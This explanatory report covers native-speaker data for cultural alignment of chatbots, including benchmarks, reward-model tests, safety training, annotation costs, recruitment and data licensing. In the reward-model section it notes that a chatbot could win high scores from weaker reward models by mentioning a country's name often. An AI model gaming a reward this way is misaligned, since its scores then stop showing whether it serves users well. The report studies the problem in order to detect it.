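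The kind of question also matters. Guo and colleagues asked locals whether they knew the answers without looking them up. For the Chinese questions, locals said they knew 96% of the answers about social norms and all of those about everyday common sense, but only half of those about particular people, places and things. For Japanese people, places and things, the figure was 17%. Web searches did better on people, places and things than on social norms. For the Chinese questions, the best of the top ten pages scored 5.63 on average for people, places and things and 2.69 for social norms.

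Speakers are therefore most useful for describing unwritten habits. An annotator asked about an obscure temple will probably look it up, which a machine could also do. *UPDESH* (2025) suggests that machines can supply much of this cultural knowledge. Its dataset contains 9.5 million machine-generated examples in 13 Indian languages, designed to reflect local culture, and models trained on it improved considerably on cultural tests.

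An answer can be factually correct and still feel wrong to a local reader. *JuICE* (2026) gives the example of a story set in Indonesia that uses the scent of jasmine to make a city seem pleasant, although Indonesians associate jasmine with funerals and ceremonies. For this project, 44 native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh marked errors in stories, ideas and advice written by models. Two speakers read each answer, and an error counted only if everyone who checked it agreed.

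AI judges then had to find the same errors. The best judge scored 0.51 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of its marks that were correct with the share of errors it found. No judge found more than 48% of the errors that people had spotted. Nearly half of the errors people found required some cultural interpretation, compared with 24% of those GPT-5.1 found. Giving the judges a list of error types with examples helped.

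In CARE, by contrast, GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.93 with native annotators'. The difference is probably that GPT-4o had a reference answer to compare with, whereas the judges in *JuICE* had to detect the problem without one. If so, a small set of answers written or checked by speakers could make automatic testing much more reliable, and cultural scores produced without such references, including many of those for machine-made data, may miss the errors that locals care about most.

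*Pak3H* (Hashmat, Naseem and Raza, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much English material needs local changes. Six Pakistani students sorted 17,846 items from three English test sets by whether a direct Urdu translation would make sense. They judged that 85% could be translated directly. The share needing adaptation, or not fitting Pakistan at all, was 8% for everyday instructions, 16% for safety questions and answers, and 34% for questions about common misconceptions.

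The students then replaced Western names, laws and customs with Pakistani ones, and corrected machine translations of all the items. Models were less helpful in Urdu than in English, and the gap was wider on the adapted items. These items differ in content from the English originals, so some of the extra gap may come from harder questions. The 85% is also an upper limit of sorts, because a project that starts from English leaves out subjects that only Urdu speakers would have raised.

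### Testing reward models on culture

A developer usually has to choose a reward model before training a chatbot, and training one with every candidate would be expensive. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* introduces CARB, a test meant to predict which reward models will work on cultural questions. Its 8,576 test sets cover common knowledge, values, safety and language across ten cultures. In each set, the reward model must pick the one suitable answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The best model averaged 76.5%, and values were the hardest area.

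Speakers supplied only part of CARB. GPT-4o wrote questions from English descriptions of cultures, then translated them, along with questions from the World Values Survey, into the other languages. AI models also wrote the answers. A strong model given the right cultural reference wrote the good answer, and models deliberately given the wrong references wrote the bad ones. Three people corrected the prompts, and three annotators checked a sample of 200 sets per culture. CARB is therefore a better test of whether a reward model can distinguish one culture's customs from another's than of whether its scores match a community's taste.

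Researchers trained the same chatbot with 17 different reward models and measured how well each version did on cultural tests. CARB scores accounted for more than 60% of the variation in those results. Scores on M-RewardBench, a machine translation of a general English test, accounted for less than 10%. M-RewardBench may predict general helpfulness well, but it gives developers little help in choosing a reward model for cultural questions.

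The team also examined what the reward models were reacting to. Suppose an answer says that people in Spain greet friends with a kiss on each cheek. A good reward model should change its score a lot if the kiss is replaced with a bow, which makes the answer wrong. It should change its score very little if the words "in Spain" are deleted or the sentence is rephrased, because the custom stays the same. The team made changes like these to 100 examples each in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish, and sometimes switched the language of the answer too. The strongest models behaved as they should. Weaker ones reacted more to the wording, the country's name or the language than to the custom, so a chatbot could get high scores from them by mentioning the country often.

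The proposed remedy, Think-as-Locals, makes the reward model write its criteria before it chooses an answer. Despite the method's name, no local person approves these criteria. During training, the model receives a reward of +1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one. A second reward depends on whether the criteria made the correct choice more likely. For example, it is positive if the probability the model gives the correct choice rises from 0.5 without the criteria to 0.8 with them.

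This training raised a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 62.6% to 78.8% on CARB, above the much larger models that had led the ranking. Most of the improvement probably came from the data, because an existing method, RM-R1, reached 75.5% when the team retrained it on the same material, which included CARE, *HelpSteer3-Preference* and the team's own examples. The new way of writing criteria therefore added about three points. Nobody tested the mixture without CARE, so it is unclear how much the native ratings contributed.

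### Local harms and global harms

Aakanksha and colleagues could test whether a model that learns about harms in one culture becomes safer in general, because native speakers had marked each harmful prompt in their safety data as global (harmful everywhere) or local (specific to certain cultures).

Training used only a small part of the speakers' writing, 50 global and 50 local prompts in each of six languages. A model expanded these into 5,457 examples, about nine per prompt, and GPT-4 chose the preferred answers. The team mixed these with general examples, so safety examples made up about 15% of the data. They then trained an early version of Aya 23 with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. On a test of translated prompts, harmful answers fell by 54.7%. The model also became more helpful, winning 71% of general comparisons with the original model.

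The team then repeated the training with only one type of harm. The table below shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4 judged harmful. The first row is calculated from the reductions reported in the paper.

| Safety examples used in training | Local prompts | Global prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | about 26% | about 36% |
| Global only | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| Local only | 7.6% | 8.0% |
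| Both | 10.6% | 12.9% |

Training on local harms alone reduced global harms by 77.8%, more than training on global harms did (66.2%). One possible reason is that local prompts are less obvious, so a model has to learn more than a list of forbidden subjects. Oddly, though, adding global examples made the results worse. With supervised fine-tuning alone, local examples still did better, but by a smaller margin (69.5% against 64.8%). Aakanksha and colleagues call for more research on the difference. For now, the result is a good reason to include local prompts, but only weak evidence that global ones should be left out.

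The gains were also uneven across languages, which an average over all six would not show. Harmful answers fell by 79.0% in Arabic and 72.4% in Hindi but only 32.1% in French, where answers to local prompts became more harmful.

GPT-4 both chose the preferred answers and judged most of the results, so the model may partly have learned to produce answers that GPT-4 favors. The check by native speakers is more informative. They judged 56.7% of answers harmful before training and still judged 30.5% harmful afterward, a drop of 46%. GPT-4 counted fewer harmful answers and found a larger drop of 53%, to 14.4%.

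The experiment shows that about 100 prompts per language from native speakers, expanded by machine into a larger set, can help a lot. It didn't include a version that started from translated English prompts, so it doesn't show whether those would have helped just as much.

### Choices that speakers agree with

The evidence is thinnest on whether community data leads a chatbot to make the choices its users want. Most cultural tests avoid the subjects on which this matters. Guo and colleagues left sensitive questions out of CARE, such as whether security concerns about the niqab are exaggerated, because they wanted questions on which people from one culture largely agree. CARE does include questions about opinions, but only mild ones. For example, a good answer to whether Chinese people like stinky tofu explains that some do and many don't. Avoiding sensitive questions made the ratings consistent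 and the models easier to compare, but it also means that a higher CARE score doesn't show that a model is better at handling a real dispute.

Zhang and colleagues came closer, since the people they surveyed chose between answers that expressed different values. In one example, a user tells the chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a religious reply and others a secular one. In their training experiments, one model asked to write four answers with diverse values produced better data for learning such preferences than 21 models answering in the usual way.

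However, an AI judge both chose the preferred answers in those experiments and assessed the results. Hindi speakers would need to try the resulting chatbot to show whether they prefer it.

*CroCo* trains models in many languages with machine-made preferences instead of collecting preferences in each language, and acknowledges that this method passes on whatever preferences the reward model contains, including harmful ones. This hardly matters for grammar, because speakers of a language mostly agree on what is correct. But a chatbot trained this way would also learn the reward model's habits for speaking to a grieving parent, and those may come largely from English speakers.

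### The comparison nobody has run

The main studies differ in too many ways for a developer to compare their results and attribute any difference to the speakers. The table lists who supplied each part.

| Study | Questions | Answers | Preference labels | Judge of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dang and colleagues | English prompts, machine-translated | Models, half of them translated | Reward model | GPT-4-Turbo |
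| Limkonchotiwat and colleagues | Thai speakers | Thai speakers | None | GPT-4.1 and automatic scores |
| Guo and colleagues | Mostly native speakers | Mostly models | Native speakers | GPT-4o, with reference answers |
| Aakanksha and colleagues | Native speakers, rewritten by a model | Models | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and native speakers |

Of these four, only CARE trained on native speakers' preferences, and it comes closest to testing them fairly. Guo and colleagues also trained on its questions with MAPO, an existing method that takes its preferences from the model instead of from people. Training on the human ratings with DPO gave a higher score in nine of twelve cases, by an average of 0.12 points out of 10 over all twelve. Some of this small advantage may come from the difference between the two methods. The result suggests that much of CARE's benefit came from having the right questions, most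 of which speakers had written or selected.

Work from 2026 hasn't settled what community data changes. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026), for example, used a version of GPT-5 to translate 3,000 English preference pairs into each of five languages, including Swahili and Bengali. It compared methods of training on those pairs, but every method used the labels carried over from English.

A direct test would change only the labels. A team could take 2,000 Urdu prompts with two answers each and have Urdu speakers, an AI judge and readers of English translations label the same pairs. It would then train a copy of the same model on each set of labels and ask other Urdu speakers to compare the three models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. A second version could give each method the same budget instead of the same number of pairs, which would let the AI judge label far more of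 them.

The result would depend largely on the choice of prompts. If the Urdu speakers and the AI judge agree on 85% of ordinary pairs, their training sets differ in only 300 of the 2,000 pairs, and the two chatbots will probably behave much alike. The team might then conclude that the speakers had added nothing. It would learn more if at least half of the prompts were about insults, family advice, religion and forms of address, and if it reported those results separately.

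## Budgeting for money, time and scale

The experiment with 2,000 Urdu prompts would be fairly cheap. If three Urdu speakers judged each pair and took four minutes each, the judging would take 400 hours and cost $7,200 at $18 an hour. But first the team would have to find the speakers, adapt the guidelines, train people and set up a website. That work would cost almost as much for 200 prompts as for 2,000, so an estimate based only on judging hours leaves out a large part of the cost.

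### Costs per language and costs per judgement

Every new language needs a language lead, an adapted guideline, training, tools that handle its script, and a reviewer. *Oral to Web* (2026), a speech project covering 41 languages of Bangladesh, did much of this work before the first recording. The team ran training workshops, held meetings in eight regions to explain the project and hear objections, designed a standard set of texts, and built its own fieldwork software. It then spent a day testing everything with the Hajong community, partly to learn how long each language would take.

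The cost of judging grows with every pair and every extra rater. For example, if a developer wants 5,000 comparisons in one language, with three raters each, that makes 15,000 judgements. At four minutes per judgement, they would take 1,000 hours and cost $18,000 at $18 an hour. Twenty languages would cost $360,000.

Fixed costs add $12,000 per language if the lead works 300 hours at $25 an hour and other speakers spend 250 hours at $18 an hour on the guideline, the pilot, the training and the shared test items. This raises the total for twenty languages to $600,000, excluding software.

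| Comparisons | Raters per comparison | Hours of judging | Judging | Judging plus fixed costs | Total per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3 | 1,000 | $18,000 | $30,000 | $6.00 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 1,667 | $30,000 | $42,000 | $8.40 |
| 2,000 | 3 | 400 | $7,200 | $19,200 | $9.60 |
| 500 | 3 | 100 | $1,800 | $13,800 | $27.60 |

A small language that can supply only 500 comparisons costs almost five times as much per comparison as a large one, so a developer who ranks languages by cost per comparison will always drop the small ones first. The table also shows that a project could get 3,000 comparisons with five raters each for the price of 5,000 with three. The extra raters are worth having for insults and family advice, where the project needs to see how opinion divides, but for questions with a right answer it is better to have more comparisons.

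The four minutes are a guess, and at six minutes judging would cost $27,000 instead of $18,000. In *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages*, Diarra, Coulibaly and Leventhal (2025) timed ten people transcribing Bambara, a language of Mali. A professional typically takes three to six hours to transcribe an hour of English audio. Even with a machine draft to correct, an hour of Bambara took 30 hours under observation and 36 at home, where there were power cuts and poor connections. The fastest person got through about three times as many segments per hour as the slowest. These ratios come from speech work and don't carry over to preference data, but they suggest that time estimates based on English may be too low.

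The transcribers all had university degrees, but most had studied written Bambara for less than three years. Raters who speak a language every day but seldom read it will also be slow to read two long chatbot answers. The project team should time raters in a pilot before setting the budget.

### What projects have paid

The $18 rate comes from CARE, for which Guo and colleagues paid native speakers to rate answers about their own cultures. Zhang and colleagues report that the vendor for Community Alignment, the five-country preference dataset, set rates of $28 to $90 an hour depending on country and level of education. At those rates, the 1,000 hours in the illustration would cost $28,000 to $90,000.

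Quoted rates may also cover different things. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), a study of cultural values in four Asian countries, gives the full cost per participant-hour as about $15 in China, $18.50 in South Korea and $28.50 in Japan and Singapore. Participants received less than this, because the figures also cover recruitment, management, technical support and quality checks, some of which are fixed costs in the illustration.

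Local pay scales make a budget go further but mean paying people differently for the same judgement. The annotators of *GENDIS* (2026), a dataset of YouTube comments about gender from India, Kenya and Nigeria, earned short-term consultant rates that varied by country and consultant level. According to *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026), Tattle, an Indian civic technology group, treated contributors as experts and paid them 1,200 rupees an hour, about $13.50. Tattle had budgeted for more people than came, so it shared out the remaining money as an extra 932 rupees per workshop. A project that expects dropouts could write into its budget that unspent pay will be shared among the remaining contributors.

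Other projects pay by the piece. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), which collects exam questions in many languages, offers contributors either co-authorship or $0.50 to $0.70 per question, with higher rates for people who deliver more. One person who supplies 2,000 questions earns $1,400, while four people who supply 500 each earn $1,000 between them. The scheme therefore pays more when fewer people do the same amount of work. This does little harm with exam questions, which come with answers, but in preference data it would encourage skew toward the preferences of a few annotators.

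Piece rates can also hide low hourly pay. Speakers for *AfriVoices-KE*, a speech dataset in five Kenyan languages (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026), earned about $16 per validated hour of recording. The project's trials found that an hour of raw audio holds about 350 read sentences, while a validated hour takes 800 to 1,000. Someone reading sentences would therefore have to record for more than two hours to earn the $16, which is roughly $6 to $7 an hour. For preference data, paying per comparison also rewards people who click without reading, so hourly pay is safer.

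### Finding people and keeping them

*ELR-1000* (Joshi, Gogoi and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that probably spent less on paying contributors than on organising their work. Karya, an Indian organisation that offers paid digital work, collected 1,060 traditional recipes in ten languages of eastern India from 368 women and 26 men. It paid $8.68 per recipe, or about $9,200 in all, an average of $920 per language. Each language also needed a local coordinator, in-person training and continuing support.

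With help from local charities, Karya hired one coordinator per language, who lived in the area and recruited 30 to 50 women. The project chose women because household work left them few other ways to earn money, and they could record recipes at home. Many had never done digital work. The coordinators explained the task, helped with app problems and checked every recipe. Project managers then checked samples across languages. Some communities were suspicious at first about sharing traditional knowledge, so the coordinators explained the aims in familiar terms, and the project was open about payments and how the data would be used.

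A flat rate per recipe created its own problem because some recipes took far more effort than others. Karya kept the rate but required a minimum number of steps. Preference data has the same problem when one pair contains two short jokes and the next contains two long medical answers. Hourly pay is the simpler solution in both cases.

Participants had to be 15 to 45 years old, be able to read and write their language, and have a smartphone. These conditions are practical, but they exclude older women, who may know the most about traditional cooking. A chatbot project with the same rules would collect nothing from older speakers about what is disrespectful.

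Thirty to fifty people could complete the 5,000 comparisons in the illustration. If nobody leaves, each would make 300 to 500 judgements, which would take 20 to 33 hours.

Volunteers do leave during data collection. *Building Community-Centred NLP Resources for Puno Quechua* (Huaman, Gamarra Lafuente and colleagues, 2026) reports that a speech campaign for Puno Quechua, a language of southern Peru, lost volunteers between January and February 2026.

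| Stage | People | Share of those registered |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 396 | 100% |
| Confirmed | 292 | 74% |
| Contributed | 151 | 38% |
| Completed the campaign | 31 | 8% |

A preference project that lost people at the same rate would have to register about 255 to get 20 who finished. The 120 people who contributed and then stopped were still useful here, because each recording is complete on its own. They would be less useful to a preference project that had spent four hours training each of them.

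Meeting quotas also costs money. Wanzare and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of men and women and at least 15% of contributions from each of five age groups. They recruited through local mobilisers, often respected community figures, and paid for their travel, accommodation and meeting halls. For Maasai and Somali, recruitment coordinators also received 700 shillings for each person who completed the required hour, equal to 35% of the 2,000 shillings that the speaker earned.

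Even so, the project fell short of its quotas. Women made up 40.6% of the roughly 4,700 contributors and men 48.2%, with the rest unrecorded. Fewer than 10% of those whose age is known were over 40, although the quotas implied at least 45%. Almost two-thirds had education beyond secondary school. A project that sets quotas therefore needs money to keep recruiting after the people who are easiest to recruit have signed up, or it will have to accept the contributors it already has.

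Distrust made recruitment harder. Many participants didn't want to hand over identity and phone numbers, which the project needed to pay them, and many expected cash as soon as they finished recording. Wanzare and colleagues say the mobilisers, cooperation with government offices, clear explanations at the start and WhatsApp groups helped. Some people couldn't take part because the app failed on older phones.

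### Who can afford to volunteer

Volunteers reduce the largest item in the illustration, but few people can work 50 hours without pay. *CulturALL* (2026), a test of chatbots' cultural competence, relied on 15 volunteers from universities and industrial research labs. A Cambodian worked on Khmer and a Kazakh on Kazakh, but those working on Korean, Spanish, English and Japanese were all Chinese nationals who had studied those languages for eight years or more. Even if they know the languages very well, they are a poor choice to decide what offends people in Seoul or Lima. A project that can recruit only colleagues will often end up with such substitutes.

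Some projects use both volunteers and paid workers. Aya's thousands of volunteers wrote for points and certificates, but Singh and colleagues paid 30 Canadian dollars an hour, Cohere's standard rate for complex work, to the people who corrected translated test prompts. *NaijaS2ST* (2026), a speech translation project in Nigeria, decided against volunteers because it needed more than 250 speakers. It paid each speaker $15 for about 250 recorded sentences and translators $0.50 per sentence, for a total of over $11,000.

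Volunteers who care about a language may choose better subjects than people who want the fee, and they have no reason to cheat. Most of the Tattle contributors who gave interviews said the project's aims mattered more to them than the money. But Tattle had paid them, so this doesn't show they would have worked for free.

Pay also attracts impostors. *Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025), a speech dataset in seven South African languages, required identity documents and facial verification to reduce fraudulent submissions. The Kenyan experience suggests that such checks put off honest people too. A coordinator who knows the participants personally can do some of this screening without collecting documents.

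The case for paying contributors is stronger for preference data than for translations or sample answers, because who takes part matters more. Besides linguistics students, a project needs shopkeepers and grandmothers, who have less reason to give up their evenings.

### Who profits from open data

Whether unpaid work is fair also depends on who earns money from it. Participants in the Quechua recordings received certificates and vouchers. Huaman and colleagues released the recordings under CC0, which lets anyone use them for any purpose without giving credit. A student in Puno can therefore use them freely, but a company with far more computing power can turn them into a product sooner.

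Tarkowski (2026) argues in *noodl An experiment in equitable data licensing* that open licences treat all users as equal when they are not, so companies with computing power and capital can take over a market before local developers have used their own data. Creative Commons, which publishes the best-known open licences, has reported similar concerns from its own discussions, including that CC0 and CC BY sometimes help companies extract value from African language data. CC BY differs from CC0 mainly in requiring credit.

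Two recent licences are meant to return something to the speakers. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL) came out of consultations with African language communities. Rajab, Aremu and colleagues (2025) wrote the other licence for a dataset of isiXhosa speech and present it in *The Esethu Framework*.

| Licence | Who can use the data without paying | What other users owe | Cost in reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
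| CC0 | Everyone | Nothing | None |
| CC BY | Everyone who gives credit | Nothing more | Very little |
| NOODL | Users outside high-income countries | A benefit named by the data provider, such as money, computing or training | Users in rich countries must reach an agreement first |
| Esethu | Researchers anywhere and African companies | A fee from other companies | Every commercial user needs a separate contract |

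Whether users owe anything under NOODL depends on where they are, not how rich they are. A small university group in Portugal would have to offer a benefit, while a large Chinese AI company would not, because the World Bank does not class China as high-income. Esethu avoids that result by charging only companies outside Africa, but a start-up in Bolivia would pay the same kind of fee as one in California. Rajab and colleagues also had to define an African company. It must be registered and headquartered in Africa or, if it operates elsewhere, have Africans as its largest shareholders.

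Neither licence has much of a track record yet. Tarkowski, in a report commissioned by the Mozilla Foundation, counts one dataset under NOODL, a collection of Dholuo speech from Kenya. *NOODL*, a project page from the Kenyan research centre CIPIT, also gives the Dholuo work at Maseno University as its example. People who had helped create that dataset chose the licence in workshops. Nobody has yet shown that a community can enforce it, and enforcement would be harder for preference data, because people can rarely tell from a finished chatbot which pairs it was trained on.

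Under Esethu, licence fees must pay for more data in isiXhosa or another African language. Rajab and colleagues project that this could expand the dataset from 10 hours to 893 in a year. They assume that monthly income starts at 1% of the original cost and grows by 20% each quarter. A year's income would then be about 16% of the original cost, enough for less than two more hours at the same price. The projection must depend on many more customers or much cheaper recording, so a project shouldn't count on licence fees to pay its annotators.

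Restrictions can also harm the speakers. If a developer can get 5,000 Urdu pairs only by negotiating, it may leave Urdu out or use machine labels, and either would make the chatbot worse for everyone who speaks Urdu. Marivate and colleagues chose CC BY for *Swivuriso* because they wanted it to be widely used, although one of them helped design NOODL. They admit the licence does little for local control. They added a statement against voice cloning, but CC BY permits any use, so the statement is probably closer to a request than a rule. Wanzare led the work on both the Dholuo dataset that uses NOODL and *AfriVoices-KE*, which uses CC BY.

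The lack of a suitable licence can also prevent data from being released. Rajab and colleagues mention more than 5,000 translated sentences in Oshindonga, a Namibian dialect, that an earlier project never released because no licence would have benefited the people who made them.

Funders often choose the licence before the speakers meet. Okorie, who helped design NOODL, says that organisations paying for African datasets typically require CC0. A community that wants a share of later profits should therefore raise the licence while the grant is still being negotiated. Money paid during collection is more certain than that share, so a fair hourly rate should come first whatever the licence.

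### More languages than available annotators

*The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (Marivate, 2026) compares the number of languages spoken in several regions with the number that researchers can test. Fewer than 80 of Africa's 2,144 languages appear in any benchmark for language technology. One large collection for Southeast Asia covers 36 of about 1,300 indigenous languages, and the tests for the Americas cover fewer than 25 of over 1,000.

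Money alone doesn't explain the gap. Collecting data for all 2,144 African languages at $30,000 each would cost about $64 million. Development funders have announced more than $100 million for AI in poorer countries, according to Diarra and colleagues, though not only for language work. Finding people is harder. The 15,000 judgements in the illustration would take about 224 annotators if each did 67, the median in Community Alignment. Some languages have fewer than 224 speakers who can read the language, own a suitable phone and have the time.

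Smaller languages rely on fewer contributors, who each provide more data. *Swivuriso* collected about 500 hours of isiZulu from 482 speakers, but its 500 hours of Xitsonga came from only 198. Having fewer contributors narrows the range of voices in speech data and would narrow the range of opinions in preference data. Marivate warns that volunteers tire and drop out, and that worldwide campaigns may recruit too many people who live abroad or are well connected online.

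Collection is also slow. After perhaps several months of recruiting, piloting and training, twenty raters who each work ten hours a week need five weeks to complete 1,000 hours of judging. By then the developer may have replaced the model that wrote the answers. Aya's volunteers finished writing in December 2023, and by February 2026 Cohere had released four generations of Aya models.

Old pairs lose some of their value when a new model makes different mistakes. Speakers' prompts, guidelines and test items last longer because they depend on facts about the language, such as how harsh the Urdu word for "dog" is, which don't change when a company releases a new chatbot. A project that expects to train again should put more of its money into these and keep some for new comparisons. A yearly round of 500 pairs would cost $1,800 in judging and take a few weeks of the lead's time.

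Marivate recommends that researchers build one carefully checked dataset that a community owns and needs, instead of rushing to cover many languages. This is sensible for a research group. A company whose chatbot already answers in 100 languages can't take one language at a time, because people are already using the others, so it will have to get most of its labels from machines.

### Speakers write the rules and models label the rest

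In a mixed approach, speakers write the guidelines and label part of the data, and a model labels the rest. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to choose which pairs people should review. A general language model labels every pair, and the team trains a reward model on those labels. The team then sorts the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with their labels. It keeps the labels with strong agreement, which are probably right, and people review the pairs near the bottom of the list. The team then retrains the reward model and repeats the process.

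On two English datasets, one of conversations and one of summaries, this approach matched the accuracy of full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human work. Models trained on the resulting data did better than models trained on the fully human labels.

In the illustration, speakers would label 350 of the 5,000 pairs, cutting the cost of judging by 93%, from $18,000 to $1,260. The fixed $12,000 stays, so the total falls by 56%, from $30,000 to about $13,300, before the price of running the model. A manager who wants to save more will look next at cutting the language lead and the adapted guideline, but without them the speakers no longer set the rules.

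Machine labels worked well in the Quechua project. Few volunteers could write Quechua, so people had checked only about 15% of the spontaneous recordings. Huaman and colleagues had a large speech model transcribe another 30 hours. Adding these transcripts to the training data reduced their best system's word error rate on spontaneous speech from 13.6% to 3.15%, though the test used only about 16 minutes of speech. Transcription suits machine labeling because a recording has a correct transcription, and the large model was already fairly good at producing it. Machine labels are less suited to judging whether a joke insults an old man, because that question has no such answer and the model may have learned its view mostly from English.

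The method of Xu and colleagues could fail for Urdu if the labelling model consistently makes the same mistake, such as labelling "dog" as a mild insult. The reward model would learn the mistake, score the wrong labels as very likely to be correct and put those pairs at the top of the list, where people check hardly any labels. The method assumes that labels at the very bottom are errors and reverses them without human review. If a few correct Urdu labels are mixed in with many wrong ones, the correct ones could end up there and be reversed.

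Xu and colleagues assume that the model roughly shares the users' preferences, and they check this by showing people a sample from the top of the list. The sample is less than 0.1% of the data, which would be fewer than five of the 5,000 pairs. If the model were wrong about one pair in ten, five randomly chosen pairs would contain no mistakes 59% of the time.

A safer version would let speakers choose 1,000 pairs about insults, forms of address and family life, and label all of them. They would also label a random 500 of the other 4,000. This takes 300 hours and costs $5,400, which brings the total to $17,400. If speakers disagree with the model on 10% of the random pairs, the true rate is probably between 7% and 13%, so the developer can estimate roughly how many of the remaining 3,500 labels speakers would disagree with. The random sample can't replace the chosen pairs, because if insults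 make up 3% of the data, a model that gets every one of them wrong can still have a low overall error rate.

Even this arrangement goes back to judging the data by the dominant language's standard if the speakers' labels have no consequences. The project needs a rule, agreed in advance, that the model stops labeling a subject when its labels differ from the speakers' much more often than the speakers' labels differ from one another. Speakers should also judge the sample before they see the model's labels, since people tend to keep a label that is already there. The model must be given the original Urdu text and the Urdu guideline, because translating either into English brings back the English meaning of "dog".

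Training can also undo the speakers' work. A reward model trained on 3,500 machine labels and 1,500 human ones will learn the machine's labels wherever the two conflict, unless the developer gives the speakers' labels more weight or removes the machine labels on that subject. The developer also has to repeat the random check whenever it changes the labelling model. Each check costs $1,800 per language, or $36,000 for twenty languages, and a team in a hurry will be tempted to check only the English labels.
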